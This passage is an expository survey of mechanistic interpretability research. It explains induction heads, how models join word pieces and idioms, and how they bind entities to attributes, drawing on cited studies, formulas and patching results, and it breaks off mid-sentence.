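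An induction head has a high prefix-matching score and a positive copying score. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that copied text literally scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying. Another head, which attended to the matching word in an earlier translation of a sentence, scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process this head's output further, which the copying score would not measure. Some of their larger models also contained a few heads with high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores. These heads attended where an induction head would but did not promote the token there.

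### The change during training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training to find out what induction heads contribute to in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured this improvement as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token.

In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4, then stayed there. The rise came early in training, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and induction heads appeared in the same window. The one-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

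The models' predictions changed as expected from induction. The models became better at predicting "leys" in "The Dursleys", which occurs several times in the passage, and worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

This timing does not prove that induction heads caused the improvement, because other circuits could have formed at the same moment. Olsson and colleagues raised this possibility, writing that in large models other "composition heads" might together contribute more than induction heads do. They used the phrase almost three years before Goldfarb's post and meant something different by it. Their term covers any head that depends on Q- or K-composition, including an induction head, whether or not the head joins features from several tokens.

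To test the connection more directly, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. Each head's key at position $j$ became a mixture of the usual key and the one before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

The model learns a separate $\alpha$ for each head, and the function $\sigma$ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is close to 0, the key at "urs" is almost entirely the key of "D". The values are unchanged, so a head that attends to that position still copies "urs". These smeared keys replace the previous-token head, which makes induction possible in a single layer.

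With smeared keys, one-layer models developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lacked, and two-layer models developed it earlier. This is good evidence that one-layer models had been missing keys with information about the preceding token. It is slightly weaker evidence about induction itself, because smeared keys also help with other tasks, such as attending to "Potter" only when "Harry" comes before it.

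Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time from their small models. In those without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. They kept every attention pattern fixed during these ablations, so the results understate the importance of previous-token heads, whose main role in the circuit is to change a later head's attention. They did not run ablations on their largest models, where the evidence is mainly correlation and analogy.

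Later research on simpler data found several abrupt changes instead of one. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) used sequences in which each token depends on the previous $n-1$ tokens, under a rule that varies between sequences. With $n = 4$, the model had to match three tokens to predict the next one. Its error fell in steps separated by long plateaus. The plateaus coincided with the error of simple counting methods that match no preceding tokens, then one (as in ordinary induction), then two, and finally all three.

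Varre and colleagues explain these pauses using the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. Suppose a model matches only the last token, and small changes to its weights would still affect its predictions only through that token. If the predictions are already as good as that token allows, the average gradient is zero, and training has almost no signal for how to improve them. The proof covers a simplified two-layer transformer, in the limit of very long sequences and very large weights. Natural text contains many kinds of pattern at once, so the change that Olsson and colleagues saw may not be one of these steps.

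### The two kinds of head compared

The right-hand column of this table follows from the working definition of a composition head, not from measurements of a confirmed example.

| | Induction head | Composition head |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | The token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token | Features from two or more positions, which may include the current one |
| What it writes | That token's identity, in directions that raise its score as the next token | The features it gathers, in directions that later components can read |
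| Copied or merged? | Copied | Gathered by the head, then merged by a later component |
| Head composition needed | K-composition with a previous-token head, or Q-composition with a duplicate-token head | None in the simplest case, since one head followed by an MLP is enough |
| MLP needed? | No | Usually, though competition in the softmax can also combine features |
| Content-free test input | Repeated random tokens | None known |

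The difference in the last row matters most in practice. Induction is a rule about sameness and order, so a researcher can choose any tokens and still know where the head should attend and what it should promote. A composition head joins particular features, such as the pieces of a word. Random tokens rarely contain features that the model has learned to combine, so a researcher has to choose them deliberately. The researcher then has to work out how the model should represent the combination, and there is no general rule for doing so.

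### The previous-token head as a borderline case

The comparison is less clear for the previous-token head, the other head in the induction circuit. After it runs, position 6 contains both "urs" and "preceded by D". These features come from two tokens and are now at one position, which satisfies the first two conditions of the working definition. The third condition requires later computation to use them jointly.

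Suppose the induction head at position 40 gives position 6 a weight of 0.9 if the record "preceded by D" is present and 0.02 if it is absent. Suppose also that copying "urs" at full weight adds 5 to its score. With both features in place, the head adds $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. Without the record, it adds $0.02 \times 5 = 0.1$. If the identity of "urs" is missing, it adds nothing to that token's score in either case. The interaction is

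$$I = 4.5 - 0 - 0.1 + 0 = 4.4$$

Almost the whole effect depends on having both features, so the previous-token head technically meets the definition of a composition head. But the model does not need to form a feature for "D followed by urs". The induction head uses one feature to determine where it attends and the other to determine what it copies, and their joint effect appears only at position 40. A narrower definition could exclude this case by requiring the model to use the features jointly at the position where they first occur together.

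The Q-composition version of the circuit avoids the problem, because the duplicate-token head moves a position instead of a second token's content.

### Matching more than one token

One token is often too little to match on. Suppose a text contains "Prince Harry waved" and "Dirty Harry fired", and later "Dirty Harry" again. A head that matches only "Harry" finds two candidates and may promote both "waved" and "fired". To promote "fired" over "waved", it has to compare the last two tokens with the two tokens before each candidate. Some earlier component must combine the information from each pair of tokens before the head can compare them.

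Induction heads in real models also match prefixes longer than one token. In the Redwood replication, Scherlis replaced the attention scores of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions and measured how much of each head's contribution survived. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token preserved 99% of the contribution. For the induction head, a rule that matched a single token preserved about 65%, and allowing two-token matches added 10 percentage points.

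D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show how a two-layer transformer can match a prefix of $k$ tokens. Its first layer has $k$ heads. One copies the token one place back, another copies the token two places back, and so on. Their outputs occupy separate parts of the stream, so each position holds its recent history in order. A single head in the second layer then compares the history at the current position $T$ with the history before each candidate $j$. Leaving aside the start marker, the weight it gives the candidate is proportional to

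$$\exp\left(\sum_{r=1}^{k} \beta_r\, \mathbf{1}[x_{T-r+1} = x_{j-r}]\right)$$

The expression in brackets equals 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Each $\beta_r$ sets how much a match at that distance counts. For $k = 1$, this is the K-composition circuit from the "Dursley" example. For longer prefixes, the circuit also needs Q-composition, because the query has to contain earlier tokens too.

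Very large values of $\beta$ make the head attend only to exact matches. Earlier theoretical work concentrated on this limit, in which the head counts which tokens followed earlier occurrences of the same prefix. With moderate values, partial matches also contribute. Suppose $k = 2$ and both values of $\beta$ are 2. Before normalization, a full match has a weight of $e^4 \approx 54.6$, a match on one token has $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and a position with no match has 1. With one full match, five partial matches and ten positions with no match, the full match receives 54% of the attention and the partial ones together receive 36%. Without the full match, the partial ones receive 79%, so the head can use weaker evidence without needing a separate rule.

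This second-layer head uses the gathered tokens jointly. If $F$ is the unscaled weight for two tokens with the same $\beta$, the interaction is

$$I = e^{2\beta} - 2e^{\beta} + 1 = (e^{\beta} - 1)^2$$

Because the softmax exponentiates the summed scores, a match on both tokens counts for more than the two separate matches. No MLP is involved. Here several first-layer heads gather the tokens, each moving just one. In other models, a single head may gather more of them, as in the model whose corrected composition diagram links two induction heads to a head that attends to the last several tokens.

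D'Angelo and colleagues checked their account on artificial sequences with a vocabulary of five tokens, in which the next token depended on the previous two. The transformers they trained, including an ordinary two-layer model with MLPs, developed the same two stages. In one version of the task, prefixes that ended in the same token tended to have similar continuations, and the trained models appropriately gave more weight to a match on the most recent token than on the older one. They also found that a start-of-sequence token can serve as a neutral target for some of the attention, which keeps the model from ruling out a continuation merely because it has not appeared yet.

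### Matching on category and sound

Induction can also match text that is similar but not identical. Olsson and colleagues gave a large model lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. One head that also passed the random-token test attended from each colon to earlier lines of the same type. At "January bird" it attended mainly to "April fish", even though "grey bird" also contained the word "bird". About 65% of its attention went to the right places, compared with roughly 25% if it had treated all four types alike.

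To do this, the head needs information at the colon about both words, but not necessarily a single feature for "month with animal". If the four types are equally common and each matching category adds 1.43 to the score, the formula from D'Angelo and colleagues gives the same 65%. Some component must gather the two categories, but the induction head's own softmax could combine them.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used *HeadVis*, a tool for exploring attention heads, to examine a comparable case in Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic. One head appeared to perform ordinary induction, but it also attended strongly from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", even though "gleam" had not occurred before. The two words rhyme, and the head promoted another line break after "gleam".

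Luger and colleagues broke the head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, using a dictionary of ten million features learned from the model. The strongest pair was a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit read the feature for a line break and wrote the feature for producing one. This copying was as literal as in the "Dursley" example, even though the matching was fuzzy. Other heads in the model matched words across languages, antonyms, family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists.

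The feature "line break after an 'ee' sound" already combines information from two positions, because the sound belongs to the word before the break. Some earlier part of the model must have brought information about the sound to the line break, just as a previous-token head brings "D" to "urs". Luger and colleagues did not trace where this feature came from, so it is unclear from this example whether one head or several gathered the information.

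The standard scores can also miss fuzzy matching. HeadVis ranks heads by an induction score that works like the prefix-matching score but uses ordinary text instead of random tokens. In Haiku 3.5, induction heads in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely. Luger and colleagues note that their score does not track looser matches, because it counts a match only when the tokens are identical.

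## Joining the pieces of words and idioms

A language model has a vector for every token in its vocabulary, but many words are not in the vocabulary. Meta's Llama 2 7B (2023) receives "northeastern" as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", as Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues point out in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024). None of these pieces relates to a compass direction, so the model has no vector for the word until it joins them. This process, which researchers call detokenization, happens mainly in the early layers. The result appears at the last piece, which in a GPT-style model is the first position with access to the whole word.

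Of the behaviors measured in language models, detokenization most closely matches what a composition head does. It is also easier to study than most kinds of composition, because some words exist both as a single token and as a sequence of pieces, and the single token shows how the model should represent the combined pieces.

Early studies mostly found representations of whole words and phrases without showing how the model builds them. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained simple classifiers on the MLP neurons of Pythia, a family of open models. They found that small groups of neurons represent compounds such as "social security", although each neuron also responds to many unrelated phrases. Feucht and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify a position's own token and its neighbours from the residual stream. Within the first few layers,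 the classifiers could no longer identify these tokens at the last piece of a word, but they still could at other positions. This suggests that the model replaces the representations of the pieces with one of the whole word, but the classifiers would also fail if the information had only moved to other directions.

Subword joiner heads, described in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), might do the gathering. They attend only to earlier pieces of the current word and were first found in translation models. According to *Information Flow Routes* (2024), they are among the most important heads in the bottom layers of a language model. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) describes one in a Pythia model (layer 2, head 5) that moves information from earlier tokens to the last token of a four-token word. Such heads appear to meet the first two conditions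 of the working definition, because they bring features from several positions to one. Showing the third condition, that later computation uses the features jointly, requires other evidence.

### Measuring whether the model has joined a word

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that a model normally receives as one token into several tokens. For example, "table" is a single token for Llama 2 7B, but it can also be entered as "ta" and "ble". Their main experiments used this model and 8,933 English words.

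They measured success by what they call canonicity, the cosine similarity between two vectors:

$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(x_{\text{split}},\, x_{\text{whole}}\right)$$

Both vectors come from the residual stream after the next-to-last layer, one at the last piece of the split word and the other at the single-token word. A value near 1 means that the model ends up with almost the same vector whether or not the word is split. Splits with higher canonicity also lead to predictions more like those after the whole word. The model's top prediction for the next token matched its top prediction after the whole word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth. For example, after "ad" and "vanced", the model continues much as it does after "advanced", but after "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began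 a new word such as "draft" or "diet".

To separate the work of attention from that of the MLP, Busigin and Pinter built more than 12,000 pairs of split words. The two words in a pair share one piece, and the model joins one of them well and the other badly:

| Shared piece | Joined well (canonicity) | Joined badly (canonicity) |
|---|---|---|
| Last | po + or (0.91) | err + or (0.48) |
| First | fo + lder (0.94) | fo + od (0.51) |

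They then used activation patching. They copied one component's output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed run and measured how far the failed run's final vector moved towards the successful word. On their scale, 0% means no effect and 100% means the patched run represents the successful word as well as the successful split does.

### What attention brings and what the MLP adds

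When two words share their last piece, as "poor" ("po" + "or") and "error" ("err" + "or") do, only attention can bring information about the first piece to the last position. Patching the attention output of Layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at zero) closed 53% of the gap between the two runs, more than patching any other single component. Patching this vector from "poor" into the run for "error" moved the model's final vector towards the one for "poor".

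When two words share their first piece, the attention outputs are nearly identical, and patching them closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the output of the Layer 1 MLP closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention carries information about the earlier piece and the MLP combines it with the piece at the current position.

Patching the attention output changed predictions as well as vectors. It raised the share of failed splits whose top prediction matched that of the successful word from 3.5% to 27.6%, compared with 60.4% for successful splits. With a patch from an unrelated word, the share was 3.9%. The effect was much weaker in ordinary sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", where the same patch closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on a measure that suits both.

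Most of the attention effect came from three heads. Head 27 closed 17% of the gap alone, heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%, and all three closed 39%. Because the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects, calling any one of them the composition head would be misleading. The effect came through the heads' values, and patching their queries, keys or attention patterns changed almost nothing. The experiment's design partly explains the result for queries, though, because both words in each pair end in the same piece and so start with almost the same query.

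The heads' outputs are only weakly related to the finished word. Their average cosine similarity with the vector of the single-token word was 0.053, against −0.01 for the other heads. Two random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative, so the heads' outputs point slightly but consistently toward the word, and the rest of the network still has to form it.

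Removing the Layer 1 MLP's output at the last piece lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78. Busigin and Pinter also multiplied this output by factors between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly up to the normal strength and then fell. They conclude from the absence of a threshold that the MLP does not look up stored words, but this does not follow. Scaling a finished output tests how later layers respond to it, not how the MLP produced it, so an MLP that retrieved whole words could give the same smooth curve.

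Kaplan, Oren and colleagues had argued for such retrieval in *From Tokens to Words* (2024). They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed only the MLP outputs that pointed towards the whole word, in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could read from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%, whereas removing random MLP outputs had little effect. This test is partly circular, since they removed the vectors that pointed to the word and then checked whether the stream still pointed there. A second test avoids this problem by having the model name the capital of a country whose name they had split in two. Removing the matching outputs cut its accuracy from 88% to 41%, while removing random ones cut it to 74%. The model therefore uses these MLP outputs when it recalls a fact.

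### Whether the pieces act jointly

The Word Factory experiments meet the first two conditions of the working definition. A few heads bring information about one piece to the position of another, and replacing what they write changes the result. The third condition is harder to establish. The paired words show that the outcome depends on both pieces, but so would a simple sum. Busigin and Pinter do not report a direct test, which would cross two first pieces with two last pieces and calculate the interaction from all four combinations.

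Simple addition is a plausible alternative. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) compares whole-word vectors with the sum of the vectors for two pieces that the model processed separately. In the Aya and Gemma 2 model families, a linear transformation could align the sums with the whole-word vectors. Llama models showed little such similarity until they processed the pieces together. A good match means that the sum can preserve a lot of information about the word, though it does not prove that the model forms words by addition.

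Better evidence for a joint representation comes from an experiment with invented words. Kaplan and colleagues took 10,000 real words that Llama 2 7B's tokenizer splits into two to four tokens. They made nonwords by shuffling the pieces between words, but kept each piece in its usual position, so "ing" still came at the end. This meant that the individual pieces gave little clue to which sequences were real words. A classifier that compared residual streams at the last piece was close to chance in the first layers but reached 89% accuracy at layer 13. At the next-to-last piece, where the word is still incomplete, its accuracy was only 61%.

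So by the middle layers, the last position holds information about the combination that the separate pieces do not supply. The classifier cannot show which components put it there. Busigin and Pinter located heads that gather the pieces, and Kaplan and colleagues found a joint representation. Both studies used the same model, but they tested different words.

Busigin and Pinter can measure canonicity only for words that also exist as single tokens. Rare words and technical terms, which depend most on detokenization, have no single token to compare against. Kaplan and colleagues studied these words by inserting the vector at the last piece into a prompt for repeating a word, then checking whether the model wrote out all the pieces. For 77.4% of the words, this worked with the vector from at least one layer. It failed at every layer for the rest, so the model may not form a single vector for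 every word, or the prompt may fail to draw it out.

### Longer words and other models

Words split into more pieces take more layers to join. Busigin and Pinter split words into up to six pieces and compared, for example, "ant + ic + ipa + tion" with "part + ic + ipa + tion". They patched the whole residual stream at the last piece, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer at which the patch closed 80% of the gap. This was Layer 2 for two-piece words, Layer 5 for three-piece words and Layer 6 for six-piece words. When three-piece words differed only in the middle piece, Layer 3 was enough, so the differing piece's distance from the end matters as well as the number of pieces.

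The middle positions relay information from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter showed this by replacing the stream at a middle piece in a successful run with the stream from the failed run. The middle piece is the same in both runs, so any damage must come from what that position had received from the first piece. Each relay mattered for two or three layers, with each successive position mattering about one layer later. Replacing all the middle positions at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. The drop in five-piece words was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing each position separately, so one relay can partly make up for the loss of another.

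Longer words therefore involve more than a single head collecting every piece at the last position. Some of the information moves in steps, as in V-composition, and MLPs along the way may change it.

The division of labour held in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, which came from eight families and had between 410 million and 7.1 billion parameters. In each one, attention brought in the earlier piece, and MLPs in the same or nearby layers combined it with the last one. The depth differed, however, and it followed the way a model handles position:

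| How the model handles position | Number of models | Layer that reaches 80%, two pieces | Layer that reaches 80%, four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary embeddings | 6 | 1 to 3 | 5 to 6 |
| A penalty on attention that grows with distance (ALiBi) | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| A learned vector for each position | 5 | 5 to 10 | 11 to 17 |

Models therefore do not all join the pieces of a word at Layer 1. In GPT-2 XL, which uses learned position vectors, patching the entire stream after Layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap. Busigin and Pinter suggest, but have not tested, that rotary embeddings let a head find the preceding piece directly, whereas with learned vectors the model must first work out which positions are adjacent. GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokenizer and training data, but GPT-J, with rotary embeddings, reaches 80% at Layer 1, while GPT-Neo, with learned vectors, reaches it at Layer 5. However,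 this GPT-J model also has more than four times as many parameters. Size does not separate rotary models from learned-vector models overall, but isolating the effect of position would require models trained to differ only in how they handle it.

### Predicting success from an early layer

If the early layers do most of the joining, their activations should show whether it worked. Busigin and Pinter averaged the residual stream after Layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, once over successful splits and once over failed ones. They took the difference between the two averages as a direction and scored new splits by how far their activations lay along it.

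They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The predictor reached 0.94 on split words presented alone and 0.97 on split words inside Wikipedia sentences, with a separate direction fitted for each setting. The direction fitted on isolated words reached 0.91 on unseen words in sentences. Across the twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

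These tests compared only the top and bottom fifths of splits by canonicity. They left out the middle 60%, where the outcome is least clear, so the predictor would probably do worse on an arbitrary word. The splits were also still artificial, even though the sentences containing them were natural.

### Finding joining heads in the weights

Patching requires a researcher to choose inputs, and different inputs might reveal different heads. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by studying the weights of GPT-2 small without running text through the model.

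Their method works for the first layer, where each position contains only a token vector and a position vector. The attention score then splits into six terms. Token and position on each side give four combinations, and a constant that GPT-2 adds to every query gives two more. The term that compares the two tokens is

$$T_{qk} = \frac{e_q^\top W_{QK}\, e_k}{\sigma_q\, \sigma_k}$$

where $e_q$ and $e_k$ are again the token vectors, and the two $\sigma$ values come from the normalisation step. If $T_{qk}$ is large, the head has a built-in tendency to attend from the first of these tokens to the second.

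Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token and calculated this term for all 50,257 tokens that might precede it. For "iens", head 7 gave the highest score to "sap", as in "sapiens", and the next highest to "Al", as in "Aliens". For "tarian", head 4 ranked "Liber" first. For "Jackson", the top three tokens in head 7 were the first names "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

To compare whole heads, they checked whether each head gave high scores to pairs that are common in a large collection of web text. They measured this with AUROC, which shows how well a head's scores separate common pairs from rare ones. Head 7 had the highest average AUROC at 0.88, followed by head 11 at 0.81 and head 6 at 0.79. Head 1 had an AUROC of 0.40 and gave its highest scores to pairs of identical tokens. The position terms add a preference for nearby tokens, so a head such as 7 favours tokens that are both close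 and likely partners. On real text, head 7 did put most of its attention weight on the nearest tokens.

A common pair isn't necessarily a word or a name. For example, "of the" is among the most frequent pairs in English, but there is no need to represent it as a single concept. The scores also measure only the QK circuit. They identify head 7 as a good candidate for gathering, but they don't show what it copies or whether later layers use the result jointly. The same head may also do unrelated work on other inputs.

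Kamoda and colleagues leave open how the model avoids joining a complete word to the one before it. At least Llama 2 7B must have some mechanism for this, because Kaplan and colleagues found that in its first few layers, the second piece of a word attends to the preceding token much more than a single-token word does.

Their result can be reconciled with the Word Factory finding that larger GPT-2 models have hardly begun to form the word after two layers. The first layer may start to gather the pieces and later layers may do most of the joining, though neither study tested this.

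### Idioms

Idioms pose the same problem, but with whole words instead of pieces of words. "Kicked" and "bucket" each have a vector, but only the full phrase "kicked the bucket" means "died". In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) used eight English idioms to look for the components that produce such meanings in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google.

For each idiom, Gomes compared three kinds of sentence: the idiom ("That was a piece of cake"), its meaning ("That was easy") and versions with one word changed ("That was a slice of cake"). Gomes judged success by the cosine similarity between the idiom and its meaning at the last token, in layer 4 or 5. By layer 4, "a piece of cake" had a similarity of about 0.6 to "easy", while the altered versions stayed below about 0.45.

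Gomes then took the connections between components one by one and replaced each one's value with its value from an altered sentence. If this changed the similarity by more than a set threshold, Gomes added the connection to the circuit. Repeating this with several altered sentences and merging the results gave one circuit for each idiom.

Gomes calls four heads idiom heads because they recurred often. The table shows how much similarity fell when their contribution came from the altered sentence. A dash means the method found no effect above 0.01.

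| Idiom | Layer 1, head 2 | Layer 1, head 3 | Layer 1, head 5 | Layer 2, head 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kicked the bucket | – | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| a piece of cake | – | – | 0.15 | – |
| hit the sack | – | 0.02 | – | 0.15 |
| rocket science | 0.03 | – | 0.02 | – |
| missed the boat | 0.03 | – | – | 0.09 |
| pulling your leg | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.11 |
| under the weather | 0.16 | – | – | 0.14 |
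| faced the music | – | 0.09 | – | 0.09 |

Head 0 of layer 2 matters for six of the eight idioms but seems to play no part in "a piece of cake". Each idiom also involves several heads, including some not listed in the table. Gomes interprets this redundancy as a compromise. Each layer of this model has only eight heads, each with many functions, and using several heads per idiom lets the model still join the idiom's tokens when one head is being used for something else.

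The timing is similar to that of split words. Heads moved most of the information between tokens in layers 0 to 2, almost always to the last word of the idiom, and the figurative meaning appeared in layers 3 to 5. Some later heads also used the output of these early layers in their queries, which increased their attention to the other words of the idiom. Gomes calls this "augmented reception", and it is a case of Q-composition.

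Head 0 of layer 2, an idiom head, seems to store particular pairs of words, much like head 7 in GPT-2 small, and does not detect idioms in general. The query from "bucket" and the key from "kicked" had a dot product of 72, and the query from "sack" and the key from "hit" had a dot product of 81. Mismatched pairs, such as "bucket" with "missed", scored between 0 and 50.

The head is not very exact about those pairs, either. When Gomes replaced "bucket" with "buckets" or "pail", the average score with "kicked" fell only from 72 to 66. The head attends to "kicked" almost as strongly in "kicked the pail", which does not mean "died". It brings the words together, but some other part of the model has to distinguish the idiom from similar literal phrases. The study was not designed to find that part, because it left out MLPs and other processing within a single position.

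The similarity scores suggest, but do not prove, that the model uses the words jointly. In "a piece of cake", changing either word lowered the similarity from about 0.6 to below 0.45. If changing both left it near 0.45, the interaction would be at least $0.6 - 0.45 - 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.15$. If changing both lowered it to 0.30, separate contributions from the two words could explain the whole drop. Gomes changed only one word at a time, so both possibilities remain open. The test also covered only eight idioms and one model, and Gomes chose the thresholds partly by eye.

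In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Oh et al. (2025) studied many more idioms, 245 in total, and included the MLPs in their analysis. They gave Llama 3.2 1B sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so", which the model might complete with "old" or "sick" if it takes the idiom figuratively and "angry" if literally. They used a set of 20 likely completions for each reading.

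When Oh and colleagues replaced layer 1's attention output at the idiom's words with an average, the total probability of the figurative completions fell by 0.30 and that of the literal ones rose by 0.16. Removing the early MLPs had a similar effect. Both changes had less effect on plain paraphrases of the idioms, except for removing the first MLP, which is necessary for processing all kinds of sentence. They conclude that early attention gathers the words and early MLPs turn them into the figurative meaning. They found the same pattern across layers in three other models.

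They also ranked heads by how much removing each one favoured the literal reading over the figurative one. Of the top 20, 18 were in the first four layers. The researchers then copied the activity of these heads and the early MLPs from the idiom into a literal paraphrase, "He would kick the container because he was so". On average, figurative completions became more likely by 0.17 and literal ones less likely by 0.29, while copying from random components had almost no effect. The results varied widely between idioms, with standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.58. Because the test copied the heads and MLPs together, it doesn't show how much of the effect would remain without the MLPs that combine the gathered words.

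## Linking entities to their attributes

"Kicked the bucket" has the same figurative meaning in every text, so a model can store the combination in its weights. But the pairs in "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London." can change from one text to another, so the model has to record who lives where in its activations as it reads. Researchers call this binding.

A model can keep several name-city pairs distinct by merging each name with its city. In a GPT-style model, a head at "Paris" would bring in information about "Alice", and an MLP would form a feature for "Alice lives in Paris" before any question arrives. Alternatively, the model can leave the name and the city at their own positions, mark them as partners, and match them only when a question requires it. Matching can work with a much smaller transfer, such as a label that the two positions share, whereas merging depends on composition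 heads.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed a form of matching. In their account, the model adds the same abstract label, a binding ID, to an entity and its attribute. If the name $e$ and the country $a$ belong to pair number $k$, the activations at their positions are

$$Z_E = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_A = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

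The vectors $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ depend on the pair's number, $k$, but not on the name or the country. To answer a question about Alice, the model looks for the country whose $b_A(k)$ has the same $k$ as her $b_E(k)$.

In Feng and Steinhardt's main test text, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and the text ends by asking for the city of one of them. In LLaMA 30B, they replaced the activations at one position, in every layer, with those from a text about two other people, and kept the activations at the text's other positions fixed. For example, the activations at "France" might be replaced with those at "Scotland" in a sentence about Carol. After such a replacement, the model answered as if Alice lived in the new country, because both countries came from the first pair in their texts and so had the same label. If the model had relied on merged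 facts, the new activations would have encoded that Carol lives in Scotland, and a question about Alice would have found no match.

Feng and Steinhardt then switched the labels directly. They estimated the difference between the second label and the first by averaging over 500 samples, then added it to the activations at "France" and subtracted it from those at "Thailand". This should make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table shows how often the model's answers still agreed with the original text, corrected for its general preference for some answers.

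| Labels switched | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
| Names and countries | 97% | 99% |
| Countries, with random vectors of the same length | 98% | 100% |

Switching both sets of labels restored the right answers because Alice and France again had matching labels, although not their original ones.

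The labels do not simply encode token positions. Feng and Steinhardt changed the rotary embeddings so that the activations for the two names appeared to have swapped positions, and the answers hardly changed. The labels also work across different kinds of text. In a test with three pairs, where guessing gives 33%, labels taken from the same task gave 88% accuracy. Labels from sentences that list all the names before all the countries gave 87%, and labels from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71%. In the list version, a name is not next to its country, so a head that joins adjacent words could not have produced those labels.

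Feng and Steinhardt also found a case of merging, which they call direct binding. They gave Tulu 13B, a relative of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, a multiple-choice task that lists the options "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" before the review to be classified. They then swapped the letters in a second version and copied its activations into the original, but only at the end of each option and the space after it. This almost completely switched the model's answers, although the tokens at those positions were identical in both versions. An earlier component must have brought the letter there, so one position held both the letter and the option. They did not trace which heads were responsible, because they were studying how a model stores links, not how it builds them.

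### Order of mention

A label that depends only on a pair's number could encode the order in which the pairs appear. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a direction in the model's activations that encodes this order. Their texts list the contents of seven boxes, beginning "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and end with an unfinished sentence about one of the boxes. They collected the activations at the box's name in that last sentence and looked for the directions along which these activations varied most. In layer 8 of Llama 2 7B, the boxes lay along one of these directions in the order they were mentioned.

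Moving the activation for the first box along this direction changed the model's answer. In one text, the items after "coffee" were stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. Dai and colleagues increased the shift in six equal steps, and the model answered stone, map, map, string, watch and meat. It repeated "map" and skipped "coat" because each place in the order covers a range of values, and two consecutive steps can land in the same range.

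Adding filler words at the start of the text moves every token to a later position but leaves the order of the boxes unchanged. The value along the direction correlated strongly with the order of the boxes and hardly at all with the length of the filler.

The direction also appeared in texts that mention an object and a box without saying that one is in the other, so it mainly encodes order of mention. A model can use this order for binding when a text lists its pairs in parallel. Dai and colleagues edited only the final sentence, so their experiments do not show how the model assigns the order while reading the list. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) describes similar position-based labels in models that process images as well as text.

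### Three ways to find the answer

Order is a less reliable guide in a long list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups on nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. They found that the models combine three mechanisms:

- The **positional mechanism** uses the group's place in the list, such as "second group".
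- The **lexical mechanism** uses the entity named in the question to find the group that contains it.
- The **reflexive mechanism** uses a pointer to the answer, which an earlier step has already retrieved.

The mechanisms normally agree, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of texts that make them disagree. One text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. In the other text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from the run about Ann into the run about Tim, just before the layer in which the model retrieves the answer. Each mechanism then predicts a different drink or food:

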